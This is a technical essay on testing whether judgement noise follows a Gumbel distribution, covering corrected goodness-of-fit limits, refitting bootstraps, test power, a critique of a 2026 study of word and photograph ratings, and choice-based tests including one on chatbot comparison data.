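The standard tables for KS and A² assume that someone fixed the curve before looking at the data. In step 4, we choose m and s to fit the curve to the residuals, which makes the statistics smaller than they would be for a curve fixed in advance, so the standard limits are far too high. With 20 residuals, the standard 10% limit for KS is 0.26, but PirouziFard and Holmquist found that the correct limit after fitting a Gumbel curve is 0.17.

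The standard formula also gives p-values that are far too large. A p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the model is true. In a large sample, if the KS statistic for a fitted Gumbel curve is exactly at the correct 5% limit, the standard formula gives a p-value of about 0.43 instead of 0.05. An analyst would take 0.43 as a sign of a good fit.

Laio (2004), in *Cramer-von Mises and Anderson-Darling goodness of fit tests for extreme value distributions*, gives an example from hydrology, where Gumbel curves are a common model for floods and storms. He fitted seven distributions to Genoa's highest hourly rainfall in each year from 1931 to 1988. With the correct limits, three of the seven failed the A² test at the 5% level, including Gumbel-Max, which had an A² of 1.09 against a limit of about 0.76. All seven would have passed with the standard table's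 limit of 2.46.

More data doesn't solve the problem, because the gaps due to chance and the amount by which fitting reduces them shrink at the same rate. Capasso, Alessi and colleagues (2008), in *On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics*, give an example in which the error doesn't vanish as the sample grows. *Empirical distribution of k-word matches in biological sequences* (2008) shows the effect with 10,000 simulated samples of 2,500 normal numbers each, tested first against a curve fixed in advance and then against a curve fitted to each sample. When the model is true, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but with fitted curves they bunch towards 1.

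### Adjusted tables

Stephens (1977), in *Goodness of Fit for Extreme Value Distribution*, gives correct limits for A², W² and a third statistic, U², when the analyst has estimated m, s or both. The same limits apply to every Gumbel curve, because changing m or s only shifts or stretches the data and the fitted curve together. Testing a normal or logistic curve requires different limits.

When both parameters are estimated, the analyst multiplies A² by 1 + 0.2/√n and rejects the Gumbel distribution at the 5% level if the result exceeds 0.757. To test for Gumbel-Min with a table for Gumbel-Max, the analyst can reverse the sign of every residual. In the Anderson-Darling function of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, "gumbel" means Gumbel-Min, and Gumbel-Max requires "gumbel_r".

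These limits apply only if the analyst fitted the curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the m and s that maximize the likelihood. Refitting the ten residuals this way hardly changes the Gumbel-Max fit, with s = 0.696 instead of 0.697. But the Gumbel-Min fit changes to s = 0.86 and m = 0.44, and its A² falls from 0.61 to 0.36. After the multiplication, the values are 0.13 for Gumbel-Max and 0.39 for Gumbel-Min, both well below 0.757. The earlier value of 0.61 would have looked much closer to a rejection, but only because that fit didn't use the method the table assumes.

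The table also assumes that the residuals are independent draws from one distribution. Residuals from a regression don't quite meet this condition, because they all depend on the same estimated weights. The difference is negligible with two or three weights and hundreds of items, but with 300 weights and 1,000 words we need limits that take the regression into account.

### A bootstrap that refits the regression

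The parametric bootstrap replaces the table with a simulation. The analyst creates many artificial datasets in which the noise really is Gumbel, puts each through the same procedure as the real data, and sees how large the statistic usually gets. The documentation of SciPy describes the method for a plain sample of numbers. For residuals, we add the regression to the loop:

1. Fit the linear score model to the real scores, fit a Gumbel curve to the residuals, and compute the statistic, for example A².
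2. Create a new score for every item by adding simulated noise to its predicted score. For Gumbel-Max, the noise is m − s × ln(−ln R), where R is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Fit the linear score model again, this time to the simulated scores, and compute new residuals.
4. Fit a new Gumbel curve to the new residuals and compute the statistic again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, say N = 9,999. If k of the simulated statistics are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1).

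If 499 of the 9,999 simulated statistics reach the real value, the p-value is 500/10,000, or 0.05.

Both refits are necessary. If the analyst skips the one in step 4 and compares each simulated sample with the original curve, the p-value is too high, as it is with the standard table. SciPy's documentation gives an example in which 75 numbers drawn uniformly at random from an interval are tested against a normal curve. The KS statistic is 0.112 either way, but its p-value is 0.28 without refitting and 0.02 with it. Switching to A², still with refitting, lowers the p-value to 0.003. Skipping the refit in step 3 causes a different error. The simulated residuals then keep their full skewness of 1.14, while the regression has reduced the skewness of the real ones, so the analyst could reject Gumbel noise that is really there.

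The simulation can also copy other features of the data. If people gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, we can round the simulated scores and cut them off at 1 and 10. We then test whether the real ratings are consistent with rounded Gumbel scores, so the data don't have to be continuous.

Dependence between residuals is harder to reproduce in a simulation. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) describes two common misuses of the KS test: fitting parameters without correcting for the fitting, and ignoring dependence between successive observations. Dependence also arises in rating studies when each person rates many items. If 20 people each rate 50 words, a generous rater shifts 50 residuals upwards, and the 1,000 residuals contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. We could give each simulated rater their own random shift, but we would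 then have to estimate how large those shifts are.

Another option is to fit the curve on some of the data and check it on the rest. *PRIVET* (2025) does this with Gumbel and Weibull curves for the distances between similar data records, in most cases fitting on 80% of the records and checking on the other 20%. If the fitted curve assigns probability p to values below some point, the share of n new observations below it should fall within about

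p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n)

in 95% of cases. For p = 0.5 and 100 new observations, the range is 40% to 60%. It applies to one point at a time, so a correct curve will leave the band somewhere on the plot more than 5% of the time. The band also leaves out the error in the fitted parameters, which makes it too narrow unless the data used for fitting greatly outnumber the data used for checking.

### How often the tests detect the wrong curve

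The power of a test is its chance of rejecting a distribution that is wrong. PirouziFard and Holmquist estimated power by simulating 40,000 samples of 20 values from each of several distributions and testing each sample for Gumbel-Min at the 10% level, using correct critical values. They also included a regression test, which measures how far the points of a Q-Q plot are from a straight line.

| True distribution | KS | A² | Straightness of the Q-Q plot |
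|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26% | 33% | 43% |
| Uniform | 27% | 38% | 46% |
| Student's t with 6 degrees of freedom (symmetric, heavy tails) | 35% | 44% | 48% |
| Chi-square with 5 degrees of freedom (long right tail) | 73% | 86% | 95% |

A² has more power than KS in every row, and the straightness test has more power than both. But with 20 residuals, even the straightness test misses normal noise more than half the time. The chi-square distribution has a skewness of 1.26, close to the 1.14 of Gumbel-Max, so its row suggests that 20 residuals are usually enough to tell one Gumbel direction from the other.

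With ten residuals, passing one of these tests is almost no evidence for Gumbel noise, because the tests rarely reject the Gumbel distribution even when the noise comes from a symmetric one. Pirouzi Fard and Holmquist (2013), in *Powerful goodness-of-fit tests for the extreme value distribution*, found that at the 1% level, A² rejects the Gumbel distribution for 2.6% of normal samples and 4.8% of logistic ones, compared with the 1% of true Gumbel samples it would reject by design.

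Laio compared the tests at a sample size of 50, using six distributions from a flexible family that hydrologists use to imitate flood records. In tests of a fitted Gumbel-Max curve at the 5% level, the power of A² ranged from 26% to 81% and that of KS from 16% to 76%. A² did better on all six, by an average of 9 percentage points. Zainal Abidin and colleagues compared A² with five other statistics, not including KS, and found it the most powerful on average, except in samples of ten, where it ranked first at fewer than half of the significance levels.

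The advantages are moderate. Stephens explains that fitting the parameters brings any curve close to the data, so the statistics differ less in power than they do for a curve fixed in advance. Still, A² takes no more work than KS and has published limits for fitted Gumbel curves, so there is little reason to rely on KS alone.

Likelihoods are often more informative than either statistic for choosing between two named curves. If the noise is Gumbel-Max, each residual adds 0.09 on average to the natural log of the likelihood ratio between Gumbel-Max and the closest normal curve. Ten residuals therefore typically favour Gumbel-Max by about 2.5 to 1, and fifty by about 90 to 1. The comparison can't show whether both curves are wrong, so the tests and the Q-Q plot are still needed.

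### Exactly Gumbel or close enough?

In large samples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test can reject a Gumbel distribution over small deviations, because the 5% limit for the KS statistic shrinks as the sample size n grows. The limit is about 1.36/√n for a curve fixed in advance and about 0.87/√n when both Gumbel parameters are fitted.

| Number of residuals | 5% limit, curve fixed in advance | 5% limit, Gumbel curve fitted |
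|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

If the true noise distribution differs from the closest Gumbel curve by at most two percentage points, a test will rarely detect the difference with a hundred residuals but almost certainly will with ten thousand. The noise is the same in both cases, so the change from "not rejected" to "rejected" is due only to the larger sample.

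Ratings also can't be exactly Gumbel, because a Gumbel distribution is continuous and has no upper or lower limit, while a rating scale has both limits and usually allows only certain values. A test of exact fit will therefore always reject if there is enough data. The test is useful for small and medium samples, where a rejection means that the misfit is large enough to notice, but in a sample of 100,000 a rejection only confirms what we already know.

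To judge whether the fitted curve is close enough, we can use the KS statistic to estimate the largest gap between the curve and the noise's true CDF. If the residuals are independent, their empirical CDF is within 1.36/√n of the true CDF at every point in at least 95% of samples. In those samples, the true gap is therefore within 1.36/√n of the observed KS statistic. This holds even though the curve was fitted to the same data, because the margin depends only on the distance between the empirical and true CDFs.

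With 10,000 residuals and a KS statistic of 0.02, the true gap is between 0.006 and 0.034. We can reject an exact Gumbel distribution and still be confident that the fitted curve misstates the probability of falling below any value by at most 3.4 percentage points. With the ten residuals from the example, the KS statistic is 0.09 and the margin is 0.43, so the true gap could be as large as 0.52. That sample is consistent with both an exact fit and a poor one. Choosing the acceptable gap before seeing the result keeps an analyst from accepting whatever gap they find. This applies equally to the gaps that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report for Gumbel-Max, which are 0.095 for words and 0.030 for photographs.

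The acceptable gap depends on what the model is for. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) calculates where a high-value item ends up when an algorithm ranks it among others with noise. Its simulations with normal noise closely match its results for Gumbel noise, so a gap as wide as the 7 percentage points between the normal and Gumbel curves may be harmless for that purpose. Predicting rare, large errors requires a much closer fit in the tail. Errors more than three standard deviations above the mean are about nine times as common under a Gumbel-Max curve as under a normal one, but the two CDFs differ there by only about one percentage point, which could easily go unnoticed in a KS statistic.

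## What did the 2026 test on word and image ratings show?

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that a Gumbel-Max curve fit the residuals of their linear score model better than a Gumbel-Min curve, and that the fit was fairly close for photographs. This is weak evidence that people's judgement noise follows a Gumbel distribution, because the residuals are probably errors in predicting each item's average score, and averaging removes almost all the judgement noise.

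### The data and the linear fit

To learn from people's choices, the researchers need to link each choice to an item's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the item. They use a linear score model with Gumbel noise. An appendix contains the evidence for both the linearity and the noise.

For the straight line, the researchers plotted scores against θ · x(i) for four collections:

| Items | Scores | Numbers in each embedding |
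|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 common English words | Positivity, from a word list called SocialSent | 300 |
| English words rated for the National Research Council Canada (NRC) | Positivity, arousal and dominance | 300 |
| 21,979 landscape photographs from AVA | Average vote, from 1 to 10 | 768 |
| 23,625 photographs of faces | Age | 512 |

The relation was roughly linear in every case. The embeddings came from existing general-purpose models, such as word2vec for words and CLIP for landscapes, so nobody had trained them to produce this result.

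The researchers chose the weights θ to separate two classes, not to predict the scores as accurately as possible. For the landscapes, the classes were photographs whose average vote was above or below the median. Fitting the weights directly to the votes would leave smaller residuals, and their distribution might have a different shape.

### The reported fit

To test the noise, the researchers compared the residuals for word positivity and photograph beauty with both Gumbel curves. The KS statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, was 0.095 for words and 0.030 for photographs with Gumbel-Max, and 0.136 and 0.123 with Gumbel-Min. The paper's text accidentally swaps the Gumbel-Max figures, giving 3% for words and 9.5% for photographs.

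Martín-Urcelay and colleagues conclude that Gumbel-Max fits better. They report that the points on its Q-Q plots stay close to the line in the middle but depart from it in the extreme tails, and they call the curve a practical approximation for 60–80% of the data. They also consider the Gumbel-Min fit acceptable by the conventional standards of behavioural research but don't cite one.

The appendix gives no sample size or p-value for these tests. With 5,000 words and 21,979 photographs, the lenient 5% limits for a curve fixed in advance would be about 0.019 for words and 0.009 for photographs. If the word residuals came from the NRC list of about 20,000 words, the limit for words would be about 0.010. All four KS statistics are at least three times the relevant limit, so a formal test would reject both Gumbel distributions for both datasets, but in samples this large the size of the gap is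 more informative than the rejection.

### Is a gap of 0.095 small?

The researchers didn't fit a normal or logistic curve for comparison. We can partly make up for this by calculating the KS statistics that residuals of a known shape would produce in a very large sample. The table gives ranges because the appendix doesn't specify how the researchers fitted the Gumbel curves. Each range covers two possible methods, matching the mean and standard deviation (SD) and maximum likelihood.

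| Residuals | KS for Gumbel-Max | KS for Gumbel-Min |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly Gumbel-Max | 0 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Exactly normal | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Exactly Laplace (symmetric, with a sharp peak and heavy tails) | 0.11 to 0.13 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Words, as reported | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Photographs, as reported | 0.030 | 0.123 |

The photograph results resemble the first row, with a somewhat weaker skew. If the researchers matched the mean and SD, Gumbel-Max also fits better than a normal curve would. Normal and Gumbel-Min curves with the same mean and SD differ by at most 0.07. Gumbel-Min differs from the photograph residuals by 0.123, so the normal curve must differ from them by at least 0.05, compared with 0.030 for Gumbel-Max.

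The word residuals, by contrast, are further from both Gumbel curves than normal residuals would be, so 0.095 is not a good fit. By the same reasoning, a normal curve would be off by somewhere between 0.07 and 0.17, so it could fit better or worse than Gumbel-Max. A sharply peaked distribution with some skew to the right could produce the two reported values, but so could many other shapes.

The table also shows why a KS statistic of 0.136 shouldn't count as acceptable for Gumbel-Min. If the residuals followed Gumbel-Max exactly, its mirror image, Gumbel-Min, would have the wrong skew but could still have a KS statistic as low as 0.14, so a standard that accepts 0.136 would barely exclude it.

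The researchers need both curves because their model reverses the noise when the question changes from highest to lowest. Ratings can't confirm this reversal, because the raters weren't looking for the highest or lowest item, and one set of residuals can't follow both distributions. An earlier conference paper by Martin-Urcelay, Rozell and Bloch, *Enhancing Human-in-the-Loop Learning for Binary Sentiment Word Classification*, used one Gumbel distribution for both questions and didn't test the residuals.

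A good fit in the middle of the distribution also matters less for choices because the upper tail decides many of them, and the researchers found the worst fit in the tails. Suppose four words have equal utility, so the person picks the one with the highest noise term. That term lies above the central 80% of the noise distribution 34% of the time, and above the central 60% of it 59% of the time.

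### What does a residual of an average measure?

The appendix defines one residual per item, and the plots of photographs use average votes, so the residuals are probably errors in predicting averages. The researchers don't say this explicitly. If it is right, each residual has two parts:

residual(i) = misfit(i) + average of the judgement noise over n raters

For example, a photograph's misfit might come from a beautiful reflection that CLIP's 768 numbers barely register. Only the second part shrinks as more people rate the item. If the raters' noise is independent,

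residual variance = misfit variance + (noise variance)/n

Suppose the misfit has an SD of 0.8, the judgement noise has an SD of 1.2, and 50 people rate each item. The misfit contributes 0.8² = 0.64 to the variance and the noise contributes 1.2²/50 = 0.029, so misfit makes up about 96% of the total. With a single rater, misfit would make up only about 31%.

AVA has many more raters than that, with between 78 and 549 votes per photograph and an average of 210 (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012). With the same SDs and 210 votes, misfit accounts for about 99% of the residual variance.

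Those SDs are invented, but studies of real ratings suggest a similar conclusion. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* examines beauty ratings for OASIS, a standard image set in psychology. Individual participants agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.40. But when the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random halves, the average ratings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.976. By the usual formula for combining halves, judgement noise would make up about 1% of the variance in the averages over all participants. If a linear score model explained half of that variance, the noise would still be about 2% of what remained.

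Averaging also changes the shape of the noise. The skewness of an average of n independent draws is the skewness of one draw divided by √n. Gumbel-Max noise has a skewness of 1.14, which falls to 0.16 when averaged over 50 raters and 0.08 over 210. So even if every vote in AVA had exactly Gumbel noise, the noise in each image's average rating would be almost normal, and any visible skew in the residuals would have to come from item misfit.

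The KS statistic of 0.030 for photographs therefore mainly reflects properties of photographs and CLIP. Some landscapes are much more popular than their embeddings predict, and fewer are much less popular. This could be useful for modeling photographs, but the statistic doesn't measure how one person's opinion of a photograph varies.

### When can misfit act like noise?

Two landscapes can have the same predicted score of 5.5 but different utilities. If the first has a misfit of +0.6 and the second has a misfit of −0.2, their utilities are 6.1 and 5.3. Someone with no judgement noise would pick the first landscape every time, so the misfit makes our prediction wrong without making the person's choices inconsistent.

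The result is different if we ask about new items each time. Suppose there are thousands of pairs, each with a predicted gap of 1, and each item's misfit is an independent draw from a Gumbel-Max distribution with s = 1. The item with the higher prediction wins in 73% of the pairs, which matches the Boltzmann rule applied to the predicted scores. An analyst who saw each pair only once couldn't distinguish this person from one with Gumbel judgement noise and no misfit. Repeating the pairs would distinguish them, because this person has no judgement noise and always gives the same answer to the same pair, while the other would pick the item with the higher prediction about 73% of the time in every pair.

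This is the strongest case for using the residuals to justify the Boltzmann rule. McFadden similarly treated noise as whatever the analyst doesn't know, but here the analyst lacks information about the items rather than the people. It requires that the misfit be independent across items and have the same distribution at every predicted score, and that the items be new each time.

That last condition fails in the researchers' application. Their algorithm can ask 2,000 questions with four words each. That makes 8,000 places for about 5,000 words, so some words must repeat. People will keep choosing a word they like more than its embedding predicts, and the algorithm counts each choice as new evidence about θ because the model assumes that answers are independent once θ is known. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues acknowledge that context or fatigue could break this assumption, but this mismatch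 between the embedding and people's preferences could break it too.

Confusing misfit with judgement noise also gives the wrong noise scale. With misfit of 0.8, judgement noise of 1.2 and 50 raters, the residuals have an SD of 0.82, which corresponds to s = 0.64. Using this value, an analyst would expect people to pick the better of two items 83% of the time when the items' utilities differ by 1. For repeated choices, the correct scale comes from the judgement noise alone and is 0.94, which gives 74%. For new pairs with a predicted gap of 1, both kinds of error matter and the figure is about 71%.

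### An algorithm produced the word scores

The SocialSent word scores have a more basic problem, because nobody rated the words. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, describe how an algorithm calculated them:

1. The researchers chose ten clearly positive words, such as "good" and "lovely", and ten clearly negative ones, such as "bad" and "horrible". These are the seed words.
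2. They built an embedding for every word from the words that appear near it in a collection of texts.
3. They linked each word to its nearest neighbours in the embedding.
4. They simulated random walks along these links, starting from the positive seeds and then from the negative seeds. A word gets a high score if walks from the positive seeds reach it more often than walks from the negative ones.
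5. They rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The list also gives an SD for each word. Hamilton and colleagues calculated it by repeating the procedure 50 times, each time with seven of the ten positive seeds and seven of the ten negative ones, chosen at random. The SD therefore measures how much a word's score depends on the choice of seeds. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues mistakenly use it to measure how much people disagree about the word. People could disagree strongly about a word that has a small SD because every set of seeds leads to the same score.

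Hamilton and colleagues found that their method's scores partly agreed with human ratings of standard English. With embeddings built from American texts of the 2000s, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.28. Ignoring ties, this means the method and the human raters put two randomly chosen words in the same order about 64% of the time. With embeddings trained on a far larger collection of news articles, τ rose to 0.44, or about 72% of pairs.

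The way the SocialSent scores were made also weakens the evidence for the linear relation. These scores depend on which words are neighbours in one embedding, so it isn't surprising that another embedding can predict them. The NRC scores are better evidence because they come from people, and they also showed a roughly linear relation.

The appendix doesn't identify which of the two lists supplied the word residuals. If it was SocialSent, the residuals contain no human judgement noise, and the KS statistic of 0.095 compares the output of one algorithm with the predictions of another. If it was the NRC list, the scores do come from people, but they are averages, so the argument about misfit applies.

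### How do people's votes on one photograph vary?

We can study judgement noise in AVA by looking at the separate votes on a single photograph. These votes all concern the same item, so item misfit shifts them equally and can't change the shape of their distribution.

Murray and colleagues did this for the whole collection of about 255,000 photographs and concluded that the distributions of votes are "largely Gaussian", meaning normal. Of the curves they compared, a normal curve fit the votes best for 62% of the photographs. The other distributions tended to be skewed, and the skewed ones were fit better by a gamma curve, which has a long right tail, or by its mirror image. The following table gives the average error of each fit, measured as the root mean square gap between the curve and the votes.

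| Photograph's average vote | Normal | Gamma (long right tail) | Reversed gamma (long left tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.114 | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| 3–4 | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.033 |
| 5–6 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 6–7 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| 8–9 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| All photographs | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.043 |

The normal curve fits best for photographs with average ratings of 3 to 6. A long right tail is clearest among the lowest-rated photographs, and the highest-rated ones have a long left tail. Murray and colleagues attribute this pattern to the ends of the scale. If every vote had Gumbel-Max noise, the votes should have a long right tail wherever the ends of the scale don't interfere, including for the photographs with averages of 3 to 6.

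The gamma curve does marginally better in the row for averages of 6 to 7, which slightly supports a right tail. But a gamma curve in that range is only mildly skewed. With a mean of 6.5 and a variance of 2, its skewness is 0.44, well under half that of Gumbel-Max.

Murray and colleagues also tried the generalized extreme value distribution, a family that includes Gumbel-Max, and report that it fitted poorly. This is not strong evidence against Gumbel noise, because the family also includes curves that look almost normal, which should have fitted well. The poor result may therefore be due to the fitting method, and they give no figures for it. The good fit of the normal curve is more convincing evidence against Gumbel noise.

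In the same collection, the residuals across landscapes look roughly like Gumbel-Max, but the votes on a single photograph, which are more relevant evidence about people, are usually closer to normal.

However, the votes on a photograph come from many people with different tastes, so they don't settle how noise is distributed within one person. If normally distributed taste accounted for three quarters of the variance and each person's momentary Gumbel-Max noise for the rest, the votes would have a skewness of only 0.14, and we would probably mistake them for normally distributed votes.

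The votes also cast doubt on the assumption that all options have the same noise scale. Photographs with average ratings around 4 to 6 tend to have a lower variance than those nearer the ends of the scale. Even photographs with similar averages can differ greatly in variance. One entry to a contest on the theme "Faceless" had an average of 5.46 and a variance of 5.27, apparently because some voters found it funny and others found it rude. People ranking a group of photographs would often put such a photograph first or last, but would seldom do either with a conventional photograph that had the same average. A Boltzmann model with one utility for each photograph and one noise scale for all of them can't represent this difference.

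### The simulations and the real participants

The reduction in questions that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report doesn't test Gumbel noise either, because they simulated annotators without it. For words, they drew each simulated score from a normal distribution, using the standard deviation that measures sensitivity to the seed words. For photographs, they drew one of the actual votes at random for each image and treated the image with the highest vote as the annotator's choice.

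The photograph simulation is more realistic because it uses people's actual votes. It still doesn't represent one person choosing, because the four votes in a question are drawn separately at random and will usually come from different people. Someone who loves misty mountains would give high votes to all the misty mountains in a group, but the simulation loses this connection between one person's votes.

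The algorithm nevertheless learned faster from richer questions. With labels alone, it didn't reach 65% accuracy on photographs within 2,000 questions. When the annotator also picked or ranked photographs, the algorithm reached 65% in about 400 to 900 questions. Reaching 63% accuracy took 84% fewer rankings than labels. The researchers didn't compare the algorithm with a version that assumes normal noise, so we can't tell whether the Gumbel assumption helped or hurt accuracy.

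After quality checks, the study had 1,648 picks of the most positive word and 1,256 rankings from real people, using lists of two to eight words. The researchers used these to model how long people take to answer. Each extra word added about 0.6 seconds when picking and 4.4 seconds when ranking. They didn't report whether people picked each word as often as the Boltzmann rule predicts.

The data could have supported a rough version of that test. For each list, the fitted model gives every word a probability of being chosen, so an analyst could check whether words with a probability of 30% were chosen about 30% of the time. The longer lists would be the most informative. The study couldn't have tested Gumbel-Min noise in this way, because participants were never asked to pick the most negative word.

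### A better test

We can measure judgement noise directly by asking the same person to rate the same item several times. Subtracting that person's average rating for the item from each of their ratings removes both the misfit and the person's taste, leaving the variation within that person.

In the first experiment of *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023), 50 people rated the beauty of 75 photographs on a slider from 1 to 7, then rated them again. The slider recorded ratings to two decimal places without showing the number. This avoids the problem of whole-number ratings and makes it harder for people to repeat an earlier answer exactly.

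People might still remember roughly where they put the slider, which would make their judgments look too consistent. To measure this, the researchers paired each photograph with a first name, such as Brooke or Fred. Later, they showed participants only the name and asked them to rate the photograph from memory. They assumed that people combine memory with what they see in the best possible way, giving more weight to the more reliable source. Under this assumption,

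1/(intrinsic variance) = 1/(variance of repeated ratings) − 1/(variance of ratings from memory)

The variance from memory was almost seven times the variance with the photograph in view. Under the formula, the intrinsic variance is therefore about 17% larger than the variance of the repeated ratings. Memory was a serious problem when people rated a single image repeatedly, but Pombo and colleagues estimated its effect at only about 10% for sets of nine or more images. The order of the images did not affect the variance as long as the images were diverse.

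The variance also grew in proportion to the number of images in the set raised to the power 0.15, so going from 9 images to 75 would increase it by about 37%. The noise scale therefore depends on the experiment as well as on the person and the item, and a scale measured in one rating task may not apply to another.

Two ratings per item are enough to estimate the variance but not to find the direction of the skew from their differences. As in choices between two options, Gumbel-Max and Gumbel-Min noise give the same logistic differences. With k ratings of each item, the residuals around the person's average have a skewness of

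1.14 × (k − 2)/√(k × (k − 1))

if the noise is Gumbel-Max:

| Ratings of each item by each person | Skewness of the residuals under Gumbel-Max noise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 1.05 |

This limits the use of some large existing datasets. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* reanalyses ratings of abstract images, scenes and faces by 1,547 twins, who were asked to rate 90 of the images twice. If every twin completed all the ratings, there are about 139,000 pairs of repeated ratings. An analyst could use the differences within pairs to compare logistic with normal noise, but not Gumbel-Max with Gumbel-Min. The researchers also excluded people whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5. That makes sense for studying genetic effects, but a study of noise should keep inconsistent people unless there is separate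 evidence that they weren't paying attention.

A suitable experiment could have 50 people rate 20 varied items five times each, with the other items in between, for a total of 5,000 ratings. The items should have typical ratings near the middle of the scale, so that its ends don't create skew. If the noise were Gumbel-Max, the residuals would have a skewness of about 0.76. If it were normal, the skewness would be close to zero, with a typical sampling error of roughly 0.04. Differences in noise scale between people could still make the pooled tails look too heavy, so the analyst should estimate a separate scale for each person. The analyst can then run a parametric bootstrap, subtracting the averages and estimating the scales again in every simulated dataset.

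The experiment could also test whether the noise changes direction with the question. Half of the participants would rate how positive each word is, and the other half would rate how negative it is. If the noise always has its long tail towards the quality people are looking for, the residuals in both groups will have a long right tail on the scale each group used. If the noise is in people's impression of the word itself, the residuals for the negativity ratings will have a long left tail instead.

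Finally, the same people should choose between the same items, with some choices repeated. Suppose one person's ratings give a noise scale of 0.9 and put two words 1 point apart. If the same Gumbel noise affects both ratings and choices, that person should pick the higher-rated word about 75% of the time. If they pick it 95% of the time, rating a word on a slider involves noise that comparing two words does not. In that case, even a perfect Gumbel fit to the rating residuals wouldn't justify using their scale to predict choices.

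## What do tests on choices themselves find?

We can test the Boltzmann rule without collecting ratings by changing the list of options and checking whether people's choices change as the rule predicts. Results from memory experiments mostly count against Gumbel-Max noise. A 2025 test on comparisons between chatbots is less informative about the noise because it used only pairs.

### Adding and removing options

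For options A, B and C with weights 1, 2 and 4, the odds of choosing C over A are 4 to 1 under the Boltzmann rule, whether or not B is on the list. With Gumbel-Min noise, the odds are 5.8 to 1 with B and 4 to 1 without it. An experimenter who offers both lists can compare the odds without knowing the utilities. About 1,000 choices from each list would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level.

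If the utilities are already known, the longer list is enough. C's share of the choices should be p = 4/7 (0.571) under Gumbel-Max and q = 64/105 (0.610) under Gumbel-Min. The number of choices needed is

n = (1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q × (1 − q)))² / (q − p)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. This is how we get the earlier figure of about 1,300.

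Distinguishing the noise distributions takes far fewer choices when people choose from longer lists. With ten options, the earlier favourite, which beats any single rival 80% of the time, wins 31% of the time under Gumbel-Max noise, 40% under normal noise and 51% under Gumbel-Min noise. If we know the 80% exactly, about 40 choices can distinguish the two Gumbel distributions, and about 190 can distinguish Gumbel-Max from normal.

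In 1984, Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published a version of this test for data from everyday life, where the analyst can't take an option away from people. The analyst fits the Boltzmann model to everyone's choices, then drops one option from the data, along with the people who chose it, and fits the model again. If Luce's choice axiom holds, the two sets of coefficients should differ only by chance.

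A failed test doesn't identify the cause, because the odds can also shift when two options share noise, like the red and blue buses, or when the data pool people with different tastes. Passing a test is also limited evidence, since ten options form 1,013 different lists of two or more and the axiom could fail on any of them. In 2019, Seshadri and Ugander derived lower bounds on how much data a test of the axiom needs. Makur and Singh (2024) note in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* that the classical tests rely on large-sample approximations.

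### Do chatbot comparisons fit one set of utilities?

Pairwise choices can contradict a random utility model because the utilities must be consistent across pairs. If people prefer C to B with probability 2/3 and B to A with probability 2/3, then under the Bradley-Terry model they must prefer C to A with probability 4/5, so a probability of 3/5 would rule that model out.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, turn this idea into a test for any chosen link function F, the curve that converts a difference in utility into a choice probability. F is logistic for Bradley-Terry and normal for Thurstone's Case V. They measure how far the true probabilities p(i,j) are from the closest model of that kind:

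distance = (1/n) × the smallest value of √(sum of (p(i,j) − F(u(i) − u(j)))² over all compared pairs)

Here n is the number of items, and "smallest" means we choose the utilities that fit best. If people compare every pair, the distance is roughly the typical error in a predicted probability.

We don't know the true probabilities, so the test has to estimate the distance from the data:

1. Split the comparisons of each pair into two halves.
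2. Fit the utilities to the first half.
3. Use the second half to estimate the squared gap between each pair's true probability and the fitted one, and add up the results.
4. Reject the model if the total exceeds a threshold.

In step 3, Makur and Singh estimate p(i,j)² as Z × (Z − 1)/(k × (k − 1)), where Z is the number of times i wins in k comparisons with j. This estimate is correct on average, while (Z/k)² is too high because Z varies by chance. With p(i,j) = 0.7 and k = 10, (Z/k)² averages 0.511 instead of 0.490. To set the threshold in step 4, they simulate 400 datasets from models with random utilities and take the value that only 5% of the simulated totals exceed.

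They also prove how small a deviation a test can reliably detect. When people compare every pair k times, the limit is of order

(n × k)^(−1/2)

and no other test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Since the constant is unknown, the formula describes only how the limit changes. Four times as many comparisons per pair halve the smallest detectable deviation, and so do four times as many items. More items help because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of utilities to estimate.

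Makur and Singh applied the test to the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare two models' responses to the same prompt. They tested groups of the models that appeared most often, from the top 5 up to the top 21, and repeated the test on many random splits of the data. The test statistic exceeded the threshold in only about 10% of the splits for small groups, but in about 60% for the top 21. They suggest that a single set of ratings can accurately represent a group of about nine models.

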